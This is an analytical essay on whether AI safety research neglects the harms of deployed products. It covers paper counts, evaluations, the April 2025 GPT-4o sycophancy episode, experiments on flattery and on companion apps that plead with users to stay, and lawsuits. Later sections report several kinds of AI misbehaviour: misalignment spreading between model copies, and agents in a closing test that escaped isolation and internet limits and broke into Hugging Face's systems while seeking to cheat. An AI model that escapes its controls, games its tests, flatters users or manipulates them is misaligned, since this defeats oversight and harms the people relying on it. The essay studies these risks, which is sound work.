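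Finally, they ran a separate keyword search for eight risk areas: medicine, misinformation, accuracy, finance, disclosure, behaviour, commerce and copyright. They searched all the generative AI papers, including those the language model had not classed as safety research.

### The main findings

The search matched 217 academic papers and 67 corporate ones, about six per cent of the universities' generative AI papers and four per cent of the companies'. Only 16 academic and six corporate papers dealt with behavioural risks, such as flattery and persuasion. None of these covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots. The only papers on moderation and filtering in the database were the four mentioned earlier.

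In their safety papers, the companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and their output in both grew quickly. They consistently published little on policy or on the risks of products in use. Research on ethics and bias was much more prominent at the universities.

Strauss and colleagues also counted citations to measure influence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. But OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions seems to be missing from the data. It had about 13,000 citations, while all of OpenAI's generative AI papers in the sample had 17,709 in total. Including it would make the companies look even more influential, so the omission doesn't undermine the general finding, but citation rankings are unreliable when one paper can change a total this much.

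### What the four and six per cent measure

The four and six per cent are shares of all generative AI research, including work on making models faster or better at mathematics, though they are often mistaken for shares of safety research. The difference is large, because safety papers of every kind make up only 12 per cent of the academic total and 16 per cent of the corporate total. Even if all of the companies' safety papers, and no others, had covered these eight areas, the companies' figure would have been only 16 per cent.

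The "% Safety" column in the study's results allows a rough correction. It apparently shows the share of matching papers in each risk area that the language model had classed as safety research. Multiplying this share by the number of papers gives an estimate of the number of safety papers in each area.

| Risk area | Academic papers | Corporate papers | "% Safety" | Estimated safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
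| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% | 16 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% | 23 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 55% | 29 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% | 8 |
| Disclosure | 15 | 7 | 85% | 19 |
| Behaviour | 16 | 6 | 38% | 8 |
| Commerce | 16 | 5 | 28% | 6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% | 5 |
| Total | 220 | 70 | 39% | 114 |

The 114 papers in these eight areas make up 16 or 17 per cent of all safety papers, or about one in six, when both counts are adjusted for authorship in the same way. Rounded percentages give a total of roughly 674 safety papers, with about 430 from academia (12 per cent of 3,578) and about 244 from companies (16 per cent of 1,527). The study's appendix gives the unrounded total as 693.

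This estimate is crude. The areas overlap, because a paper on invented references in medical advice can match both "hallucinations" and "clinician". The table's rows add up to 290 papers, while the totals given by Strauss and colleagues add up to 284, so overlap or rounding accounts for about six. Removing six safety papers from the 114 would lower the share by only one percentage point. The "% Safety" column is a bigger source of uncertainty, because it is unexplained and may use paper counts without the authorship adjustment. It also combines companies and universities. If the same safety shares apply to both, the eight areas make up about 12 per cent of the companies' safety papers and 19 per cent of the universities', but the published figures don't confirm that they do.

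The one-in-six figure also doesn't measure the share of safety research that concerns deployment. A laboratory test of how often an unreleased model invents facts would count under accuracy, while a study of how a company's staff handle security alerts would probably match none of the eight lists. The corrected figure does show that the universities and companies in the sample gave these areas a minor but far from negligible part of their safety research. Whether one in six is too little depends on how much of the harm arises in these areas.

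### Work that the count misses

Some of the keyword lists are very short. The list for behavioural risks contains only variants of "sycophancy", "persuasion", "addictive" and "reward hacking". In their revised abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues name inappropriate parasocial relationships (one-sided emotional attachments), social manipulation and overreliance as harms that safety tests should cover. The abstract is clearly about behavioural risk, but it contains none of the listed words. It also contains none of the terms used to select papers for the sample, such as "language model", so a search of this version would have missed the paper.

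The lists can also match too many papers. A paper on using a language model to summarise financial news matches the finance list even if it never mentions risk, which may be why the study classed only 18 per cent of the finance papers as safety research. Although reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training by exploiting a loophole instead of doing what its developers wanted, is a standard alignment topic, a laboratory study of it counts under behavioural risks. Even the 22 papers in that category may therefore include some that have nothing to do with how products affect people.

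The choice of institutions also matters because the sample leaves out the makers of companion apps, the hospitals and banks that use AI, and every university outside the six, unless one of their researchers co-wrote a paper with someone at the eleven institutions. Those six are leading centres of AI research. Psychologists and doctors elsewhere may well do more of the work on how people use chatbots, but the study cannot show whether they do.

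The search ended in March 2025, and companion chatbots have since received much more attention. Ibrahim and colleagues mention litigation against major developers, an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission and a hearing in the US Senate. They also describe 2025 research that studied emotional well-being by combining millions of ChatGPT conversations with repeated surveys of the users. The count therefore describes the first years of the chatbot boom better than it describes research priorities in 2026.

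Companies also keep some research private. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives several reasons. A method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, so publishing it would help competitors. Details of a safeguard can help attackers defeat it. Sometimes researchers don't want to spend weeks writing a paper. The risk of helping attackers is especially relevant to deployment practice, since a company that publishes exactly how it detects stolen accounts helps thieves avoid detection. Strauss and colleagues see some sign of growing secrecy, since Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, and they cite press reports that it was withholding research for competitive reasons.

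Even a complete count of research would miss most deployment work, which isn't research. A team of fifty people who review flagged conversations around the clock may never write a paper, while a doctoral student in interpretability may write three in a year. Dividing papers by authorship accounts for who wrote them but not for how much work they took. Paper counts can support a claim that researchers publish little about systems in use, but they are weak evidence of how much effort goes into running those systems safely.

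### Why so few papers deal with deployment

Strauss and colleagues blame both companies' reluctance to document harm from their own products and a concern with existential risk that treats the model itself as the danger. They point to OpenAI, which published work on staged release and misuse of its models in its early years but then, they say, turned toward existential risks and profitable applications.

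Their figures only partly fit the commercial explanation. The gap between the companies' four per cent and the universities' six comes almost entirely from medicine and misinformation, which account for three per cent of the universities' papers but only about one per cent of the companies'. In the other six areas combined, the companies are slightly ahead, with 3.5 per cent against 3.2. The companies' share of papers on accuracy is twice the universities', which makes commercial sense because customers notice invented facts and broken code. The two groups are about level on behavioural risks, at roughly 0.4 per cent each, although one would expect a company with an engaging product to be most reluctant to study these.

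University researchers also wrote little on most of these subjects, even though they have no chatbot revenue to protect. A lack of data better explains why they wrote little, which is why Strauss and colleagues want companies to give outside researchers access to telemetry.

One of their examples fits their argument poorly. They criticise Anthropic for announcing work on interpretability and on its model's values without, in their view, investing proportionately in research on safeguards, even though it has documented real misuse, including recruitment fraud, malware and networks of automated social media accounts. But finding those cases and publishing a report on them is safety work on a deployed product. It takes investigators and monitoring systems, and very little of that work shows up in a count of research topics.

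The explanation from existential risk is harder to test, but a count by Delaney and colleagues provides some evidence. They classified 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Among the topics most closely tied to fears of AI escaping human control, they found three papers on power-seeking, one on "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately make deceptive to study them) and none on controlling models that might be working against their developers. The largest category, with 31 papers or 39 per cent, was improving the use of human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful. If fear of catastrophe alone had set the companies' agenda, one would expect more papers on the first three topics and fewer on human feedback.

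That inference has limits, because the human feedback category includes methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, which many researchers study because they fear catastrophe. Interpretability, with 19 papers, has supporters with similar concerns. Most plausibly, companies favour research that both addresses future risks and improves their current products, and neither aim gives them much reason to study how those products affect users.

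### Earlier counts and their definitions

Strauss and colleagues say that their results broadly confirm two earlier studies. The earlier studies are useful as history, but neither could have shown that researchers neglect deployment, because both excluded most deployment research from the start.

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a map of science built by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. The map groups papers into clusters by which ones cite one another. They used keywords to find 42 candidate clusters, read 20 to 30 titles from each, and cut the list to 13. They then checked random samples of papers and discarded any cluster in which less than 40 per cent looked relevant. The remaining eight clusters contained 15,197 papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning,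 in which a system learns what its goal should be instead of being given one.

They defined AI safety as primarily technical research, as opposed to legal, political or social research, and warned that the count was exploratory even within their three subjects. The largest cluster, with 4,406 papers, dealt almost entirely with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, such as a stop sign with a few stickers that a computer reads as a speed limit. So in the years before ChatGPT, a large part of what counted as safety research concerned deliberate attacks, many of them on image recognition. This technical work had obvious uses in deployed systems and little to do with the existential risks that critics now blame for the field's priorities.

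Delaney and colleagues stated that they left out research on correcting systems after deployment, on technical tools for governance, and on "systemic" safety, which concerns the settings in which AI operates. Their percentages are therefore not shares of all safety work, and they don't show how much companies did about deployed systems. The researchers wanted to help outside funders avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway, so they considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. They named three neglected topics, all technical, that companies had little reason to take up: model organisms, safety by design and multi-agent safety, which deals with risks from AI systems interacting with each other.

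The study also shows how easily a small count can go wrong. The researchers had to publish a correction because a fault in their code had excluded some relevant papers from the first version. Strauss and colleagues took some of their data on Anthropic and OpenAI from the same collection, so the two studies are not fully independent.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), also at Georgetown, uses a wider definition of AI safety that includes algorithmic fairness and gender bias. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* puts the total at about 30,000 articles between 2017 and 2022. It finds that the field grew by 315 per cent over that period but estimates that it still made up only two per cent of all AI research. ETO's update to the end of 2023, *Still a drop in the bucket*, describes continued fast growth. In ETO's more recent country figures, American authors account for 11,829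 articles between 2019 and 2024, or 21 per cent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. That is nearly fifty times the number of safety papers in the Strauss sample, partly because ETO covers the whole world and every kind of AI.

### What safety tests cover

Tests matter more than most research because companies and governments use them to decide whether to release or restrict a model. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) proposed sorting tests into three layers by what they examine. For a chatbot that spreads false health claims, a capability test measures how often it produces them. A human interaction test measures whether people believe the claims, which may depend on who is asking and whether the product carries a warning. A systemic impact test looks for wider effects, such as a loss of trust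 in health authorities.

The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, then collected every relevant evaluation known to them and their reviewers up to 10 October 2023. They included a test only if somebody had already applied it to a generative AI system. Most of the tests examined capabilities, while tests of human interaction and systemic impact were rare. Three quarters dealt with text, four tests dealt with audio and none with video. Coverage was thin even among the 83 evaluations of how systems represent social groups. Of these, 17 per cent were about binary gender and occupation, and there was very little on age, religion, disability or class.

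Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that their collection of safety evaluations is incomplete. Because it draws on what a group of AI researchers already knew, it will favour the tests that AI researchers write. Psychologists who study trust in chatbots may not call their experiments safety evaluations, and a social scientist measuring trust in the news may not name a particular AI system. Still, the imbalance they found is plausible for practical reasons. A capability test is a file of questions that a computer can run overnight and anyone can reuse on the next model. If a study follows people for three months to see how using a chatbot changes them, the company may have replaced the model by the time it ends.

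Ibrahim and colleagues explain that most safety evaluations miss some harms that build up through ordinary use. Researchers usually send a model one prompt and judge one reply, and tests that involve longer conversations usually assume a user who is trying to make the model misbehave. For example, a companion chatbot might tell a lonely user that it enjoys their company. This is harmless once, but may be quite harmful if it happens every night for six months. Other behaviour appears only after several exchanges, so a test that stops at the first reply will miss it.

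A classifier can detect manipulative wording, but only a study of users can show whether the wording changed their minds. Ibrahim and colleagues think that not every test needs volunteers. Once an experiment has shown that a certain pattern of replies makes people dependent, researchers can test later models for that pattern automatically. If so, the two kinds of test complement each other, and funding only the cheap automated ones would leave researchers unsure what they measure.

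The same gap affects tests for catastrophic harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring what a person can do with an AI system's help that they could not do otherwise, and applies this idea to malicious tasks. Standard tests score the model's replies in isolation. Scores often rise with the model's general ability, so a company can present ordinary technical progress as progress on safety. A model that answers chemistry questions well may not help a novice make a weapon, because the novice still has to understand the answers and act on them. The call for tests that involve people is therefore separate from the call to move money from catastrophic risks to everyday ones, though critics often make both.

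### What developers report about social impact

The largest audit of reporting, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources published later, most of them by outsiders. It covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. For each subject, a report scored 0 if it gave no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result.

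Developers scored 0.77 on average and outside evaluators 2.64, but the two groups entered the sample in different ways. The researchers found outside papers by searching for evaluations on these subjects and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so most contained a detailed evaluation. They included a developer's report because the developer had released a model, whatever the report covered. The gap shows that outsiders supply detail that developers leave out, but not that the average outsider is more than three times as diligent.

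Comparisons over time are better evidence because they measure developers against their own past reporting. Meta reported in detail on bias for its early language models but only vaguely for its latest one in the sample, and Reuel and colleagues saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Reporting on bias was less steady. Its average score was 0.32 for models released in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 for those released in the third, though the third-quarter figure covers just 11 models. Only eight per cent of developers' reports mentioned the labour of data workers and moderators.

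The audit has two limits that matter to the critics' case. First, it uses a classification by Solaiman and colleagues and covers only their "base level", the properties of a model that can be assessed without a particular application. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects on trust, inequality and employment, which depend on how people use a system. They also excluded joint evaluations with bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, because those dealt with subjects like biosecurity. The audit therefore can't show how testing divides between models and products, or between everyday and catastrophic harm. Second, it measures what developers disclosed, which may be less than what they tested.

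The researchers also interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers, which gives more direct evidence of motives than counting papers. One interviewee from a company said that evaluations often ran only if they helped product adoption, affected business measures or met a regulatory demand. Another said companies had stopped reporting on the environment because it had become "a touchy subject". Sensitive content was tested intensively, which one interviewee attributed to companies' fear for their reputation. Ten people are too few to represent the industry, but their accounts match the reports, where sensitive content was the most consistently covered of the seven subjects and moderators' working conditions were among the least.

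## Harm from product design

Two companies can build companion apps on the same model, one that says goodbye when a user wants to leave and one that begs them to stay. Applied to products, the critics' first premise is that design choices like these cause a good deal of harm, and that changing the design would reduce it even if the model stayed the same.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing how people will use it. Their main example, in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or file. The email might tell an employee that a project deadline is urgent and ask her to open the attachment, as ordinary emails between colleagues do every day. Only the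 attachment is harmful, and the model has no access to it, so it can't distinguish the fraudster's request from an honest one and could avoid ever helping with phishing only by refusing to write emails.

This differs from jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get round a model's training. Better training might stop jailbreaks, but the fraudster doesn't need one. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse have to sit outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of known malicious web addresses. They also think it is easier to catch fraudsters afterwards than to train a model to refuse them. An investigator can look through hundreds of requests from one account, and perhaps at the attack itself, whereas the model has to respond to each request as it arrives.

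Despite its broad title, the argument mainly concerns misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor say it applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They accept that models should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They also think it makes sense to study models to understand the harm from wrong medical or legal advice. Email scanners aren't part of the AI product, so the phishing example is a better argument for deployment practice and outside defences than for spending on product design.

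The argument that safety depends on deployment is weakest for dangers that remain when a model is used outside its original product. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, can run it without the developer's filters, monitoring or system prompt. If the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, those safeguards won't prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the information is already online, and that the hard parts are getting the materials, growing the cells and spreading the result. They were writing about the models of 2024, and their reply becomes less reassuring as models get better at practical laboratory problems. The phishing argument won't go out of date in the same way, because even a very capable model can't inspect an attachment it isn't shown.

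The phishing argument also doesn't cover a model that tends to deceive the people supervising it. Such a model might hide its mistakes at a bank as readily as at a hospital. The obvious remedy would be to change its training, since the deception wouldn't come from missing context.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues only that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also think alignment has some use. They are still right that no amount of research on models will stop misuse that looks exactly like ordinary use. But this doesn't show that model research gets too much money, and it has little bearing on harm to people who use a product as its makers intended.

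### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two explanations. In the first, a brief post titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was published on 2 May 2025 and contains most of the detail.

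During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals, covering matters such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all.

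The update did well in OpenAI's standard pre-release tests and in an A/B test with a small number of users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but it hadn't made their work part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for harm by malicious users.

The company's expert testers, who chat with each new model before launch, came closest to finding the problem. Some said that the model "felt" slightly off, although several were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed this unease against favourable numbers and released the update because users had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The A/B test was a poor check because users' approval was part of both the training and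 the evaluation, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well in both.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about personality, deception or reliability block a launch even when the metrics were good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, announce even small updates, and let volunteers try some versions before release.

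More basic research on sycophancy probably wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from releasing a sycophantic model. Researchers already knew that human raters favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI's own rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. The company lacked a sycophancy test that could stop a release. Writing such a test is technical research, but management has to decide that a bad result will delay the launch.

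OpenAI could have prevented this release using only what it knew at the time. But doing so would have meant overruling good results because of a vague impression, and a company that did this routinely would also hold back many harmless updates. A good test would have made the decision much easier. The episode therefore supports the critics' claim about where things go wrong more than it supports moving money out of research. It also suggests that a donor who paid for such a test would have achieved little unless OpenAI agreed to use it.

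OpenAI's accounts describe what the model did but don't measure what happened to the people who took its advice. Experiments can give some idea of those effects.

### Experiments on flattery

Strauss and colleagues found very few papers on flattery or persuasion, but researchers have since published several large experiments. Many of these experiments vary how a model behaves while keeping the underlying model the same, which is a good way to test whether the design causes the harm.

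In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 leading models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. On general requests for advice, human answers endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. Given statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they endorsed the act 47 per cent of the time.

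The study's headline figure, that AI affirms users 49 per cent more often than humans do, seems to be a simple average of those three numbers. It isn't a relative increase. For the Reddit posts, the human rate is zero only because the researchers picked posts where the forum had condemned the writer. The rates for advice and harmful acts leave out replies that took no clear side, which were apparently the majority. Flattery is clearly common in these models, but the 49 per cent figure is not a good measure of how common it is.

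Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

On seven-point scales, flattery raised participants' belief that they were right by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined disputes and by 1.04 points in the live chats. It lowered their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points respectively. The effects were smaller but still clear in the live chats, which were the more realistic setting. Participants also rated the quality of flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher, and were about 13 per cent more willing to come back for similar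 advice. The "dependence" in the title refers mainly to this stated willingness, since nobody tracked whether people returned.

A warm, human-like style had no significant effect on these judgements compared with a machine-like one. Participants trusted a reply less when the researchers told them it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Product designers would therefore probably not solve the problem by labelling replies as AI-generated or making their tone cooler. The content of the advice has to change, so the remedy for this harm, at least, is likely to involve training.

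The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral group, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left out "neutral" replies because readers often took them as approval. That is a fair reason, but the size of each effect remains unknown.

### Apps that discourage users from leaving

Flattery can be an accident of training, but a companion app that pleads with users not to leave looks more like a commercial choice. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond to a goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o posed as a user, exchanged four messages with a character and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers then classified the characters' replies.

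The researchers classed 59 per cent of PolyBuzz's replies to farewells as manipulative, 57 per cent of Talkie's, 31 per cent of Replika's, 26.5 per cent of Character.ai's and 13.5 per cent of Chai's. Flourish, a well-being app run as a public benefit corporation, had none. The 37 per cent in the study's abstract is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31 per cent. The researchers also call the farewells real in the abstract, although a program wrote the users' side of each conversation.

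The audit can't show that anyone at these companies decided to make characters plead with users to stay. Character.ai hosts millions of user-created characters, and a clingy goodbye may come from a character's author or from the fiction the model learned from. The Flourish result does show that a companion app can let users leave without pleading.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit, and participants could leave at any time. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read the same manipulative replies, or a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

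| Reply to the user's goodbye | Average further stay | Average further messages | Significantly more likely to quit the app? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | – |
| Hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | No |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 63 seconds | 1.6 | Yes |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | Yes |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | No |
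| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | Yes |

The hint had a large effect by the usual standards. The difference in time was about one standard deviation, a measure of how much participants vary, and the difference in messages was 1.3 standard deviations. The study's claim of a fourteenfold increase in engagement is based on the number of messages, which had a baseline close to zero. Enjoyment didn't explain any of the longer stays. Curiosity explained part of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and three quarters of the users had repeated that they wanted to leave.

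One sentence was enough to keep users chatting for an extra 82 seconds. That isn't an injury, but it is influence they didn't ask for or enjoy. As the last column of the table shows, users punish pleading and threats, so companies have some reason to remove these themselves. The hint kept people longest and provoked no significant backlash on any measure, so complaints alone won't lead companies to remove it.

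### Loneliness and attachment over several weeks

Emotional dependence takes longer than a single session to develop. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known long trial, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation.

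On average, participants ended the month very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. The comparison between designs is more reliable because the researchers assigned the designs at random. After adjusting for time spent, they found that people who used either voice were less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those who used text. The differences were tiny, at most 0.04 points on a four-point loneliness scale and 0.11 on a five-point dependence scale, but they go against the idea that a more human-sounding chatbot necessarily makes people more dependent. However, the adjustment may hide an effect of the design, because people spent longer with the expressive voice (6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text), and extra time is one of critics' concerns.

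In a trial by Fang and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This would be the most worrying result if heavy use were the cause, but the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, and someone whose month was going badly may have chatted more. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, so the trial included few people who resemble the heavy users of companion apps.

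Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's friendliness more precisely in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They added a pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to the internal activity of one of Meta's public models. The more of this pattern they added, the more the model sought a relationship with the user. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of five versions for short conversations every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation, for comparison.

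On 100-point scales, the relationship-seeking versions made people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than the versions that avoided relationships, and 10 points more likely to feel understood, but they were no more helpful. People found them 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, so early ratings overstated how much people would like them later. This is a problem for any company that trains on quick feedback, as OpenAI did in April 2025. Attachment was strongest with moderately friendly versions, and the typical model released in 2025 already leaned toward moderate friendliness on the same scale.

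Kirk and colleagues found that four weeks of conversation did not discernibly benefit users' psychological and social health. The friendlier designs therefore produced attachment without improving people's lives, though the lack of benefit isn't evidence of harm. Some features that sound risky made no difference. For instance, the model's ability to remember earlier conversations had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. The trial depended on a technique from interpretability research, so in this case technical work supplied the evidence about product design.

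In a smaller trial, 183 people either talked to Replika, a commercial companion app, or played word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*). The groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. Participants who saw the chatbot as more human-like reported a greater impact on their relationships, but the scale didn't distinguish good effects from bad ones. With so few people, the trial could easily have missed a small effect in either direction.

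Some research has found benefits from AI companions. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants who used a chatbot daily for a week felt less lonely after each session. Loneliness also fell in the control group, but on most days the chatbot users ended up less lonely. A later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), describes an experiment in which a companion relieved loneliness about as well as a conversation with a human stranger. In another experiment, daily texting with a chatbot helped less than texting with another person, but the human pairs had briefly met beforehand. The review also cites a six-week study of students in which a companion designed for wellness improved well-being.

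These experiments support part of the first premise. Design choices can change how attached people become, how long they stay and how they judge their own behaviour, even when the underlying model is the same. For most adults who use chatbots a few minutes a day, the measured effects on loneliness and well-being are small, mixed or absent. To show serious harm from product design, critics have to look at heavier or more vulnerable users, and much of the public evidence about them comes from court cases.

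### Lawsuits and official inquiries over minors

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.ai, in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to seem human and to keep children talking, without adequate protection for minors. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, including product liability claims as long as they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas the characters expressed. The ruling is legally important for the critics because it treats a chatbot's design as something that can be defective. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so the ruling did not establish that the design caused the death.

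Character Technologies and Google, another defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several brought by other families, but a settlement doesn't establish what caused the harm.

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy in California who had also died by suicide sued OpenAI. In their complaint, they blame design choices in GPT-4o, including its agreeableness and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death. The April episode makes the allegation about agreeableness plausible, but evidence that a model flatters people in general doesn't establish how it affected one user.

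In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for effects on children, how they limit those effects and how they make money from engagement. It used a power to collect information for a study, which doesn't require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. The orders show the Commission's concerns, but they aren't evidence that the companies did anything wrong.

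The court cases could supply evidence that experiments can't. The long trials studied adults who chatted briefly each day, and no researcher could ethically assign a vulnerable teenager to months of intense conversation with a companion chatbot. The companies' records contain what such users typed, how the product replied and what staff knew about it. Plaintiffs can demand those records, but if a case settles before trial, the public may never see them.

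## Safety failures in how AI companies operate their systems

The court cases concern products that the public can use, but several of the best-documented safety failures of 2026 happened inside AI companies, during tests that involved no customers. These failures are relevant to the critics' first premise as it applies to deployment practice, which is that much of the harm from AI comes from how companies run their systems.

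### Why public release is a poor dividing line

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues against relying on pre-release testing for AI. Manufacturers test products this way, for example by crash-testing cars and checking toys for choking hazards, because the main danger is to the buyer. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, counted its own past work among the efforts that focused on such testing.

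A powerful model can endanger people who never use it, even long before launch. Thieves might steal it, employees might misuse it, or it might pursue a goal nobody gave it while working as an agent inside the company. Tests run just before launch come too late to prevent harm in the preceding months.

METR still considers pre-release testing necessary, but it wants companies to test for dangerous abilities earlier, before their own staff use a model widely. It also wants them to secure and monitor models internally and publish the rules they follow. It called these measures "much more neglected" than pre-release testing, though it gave no figures. Some of them are research, such as forecasting what the next model will be able to do, and others are deployment practice, such as monitoring. METR's argument therefore only partly supports moving money out of research.

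Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026) describes one way that even early tests can miss a problem. A model may start with mostly harmless motivations and pass every test, then adopt a dangerous goal in some rare situation that arises only in real work, such as an unusually ambitious task. The goal could then spread to other copies of the model through the code, notes and stored memories they share. Redwood's example of a trait spreading during use is xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on X.

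Redwood thinks that lasting, widespread hostility is still quite unlikely to arise this way, because current models are unreliable and bad at stealth and long-term planning. It expects models to improve in these areas. Of the five companies whose reports it reviewed, only Anthropic had discussed this kind of spread for a particular model. If Redwood is right, companies have to keep checking a model's behaviour for as long as they use it, but somebody first has to invent good ways to do so.

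Internal use also matters more than it did when METR first made its argument. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how Anthropic uses AI to develop AI, and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic had not released the models that provided this help, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Outsiders can't fully check METR's finding because Anthropic redacted the public version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

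### What the companies had set up wrongly

The July break-in at Hugging Face began as a safety test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software, so that it could decide which safeguards they needed. The agents were supposed to work separately and without open access to the internet. They got round both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

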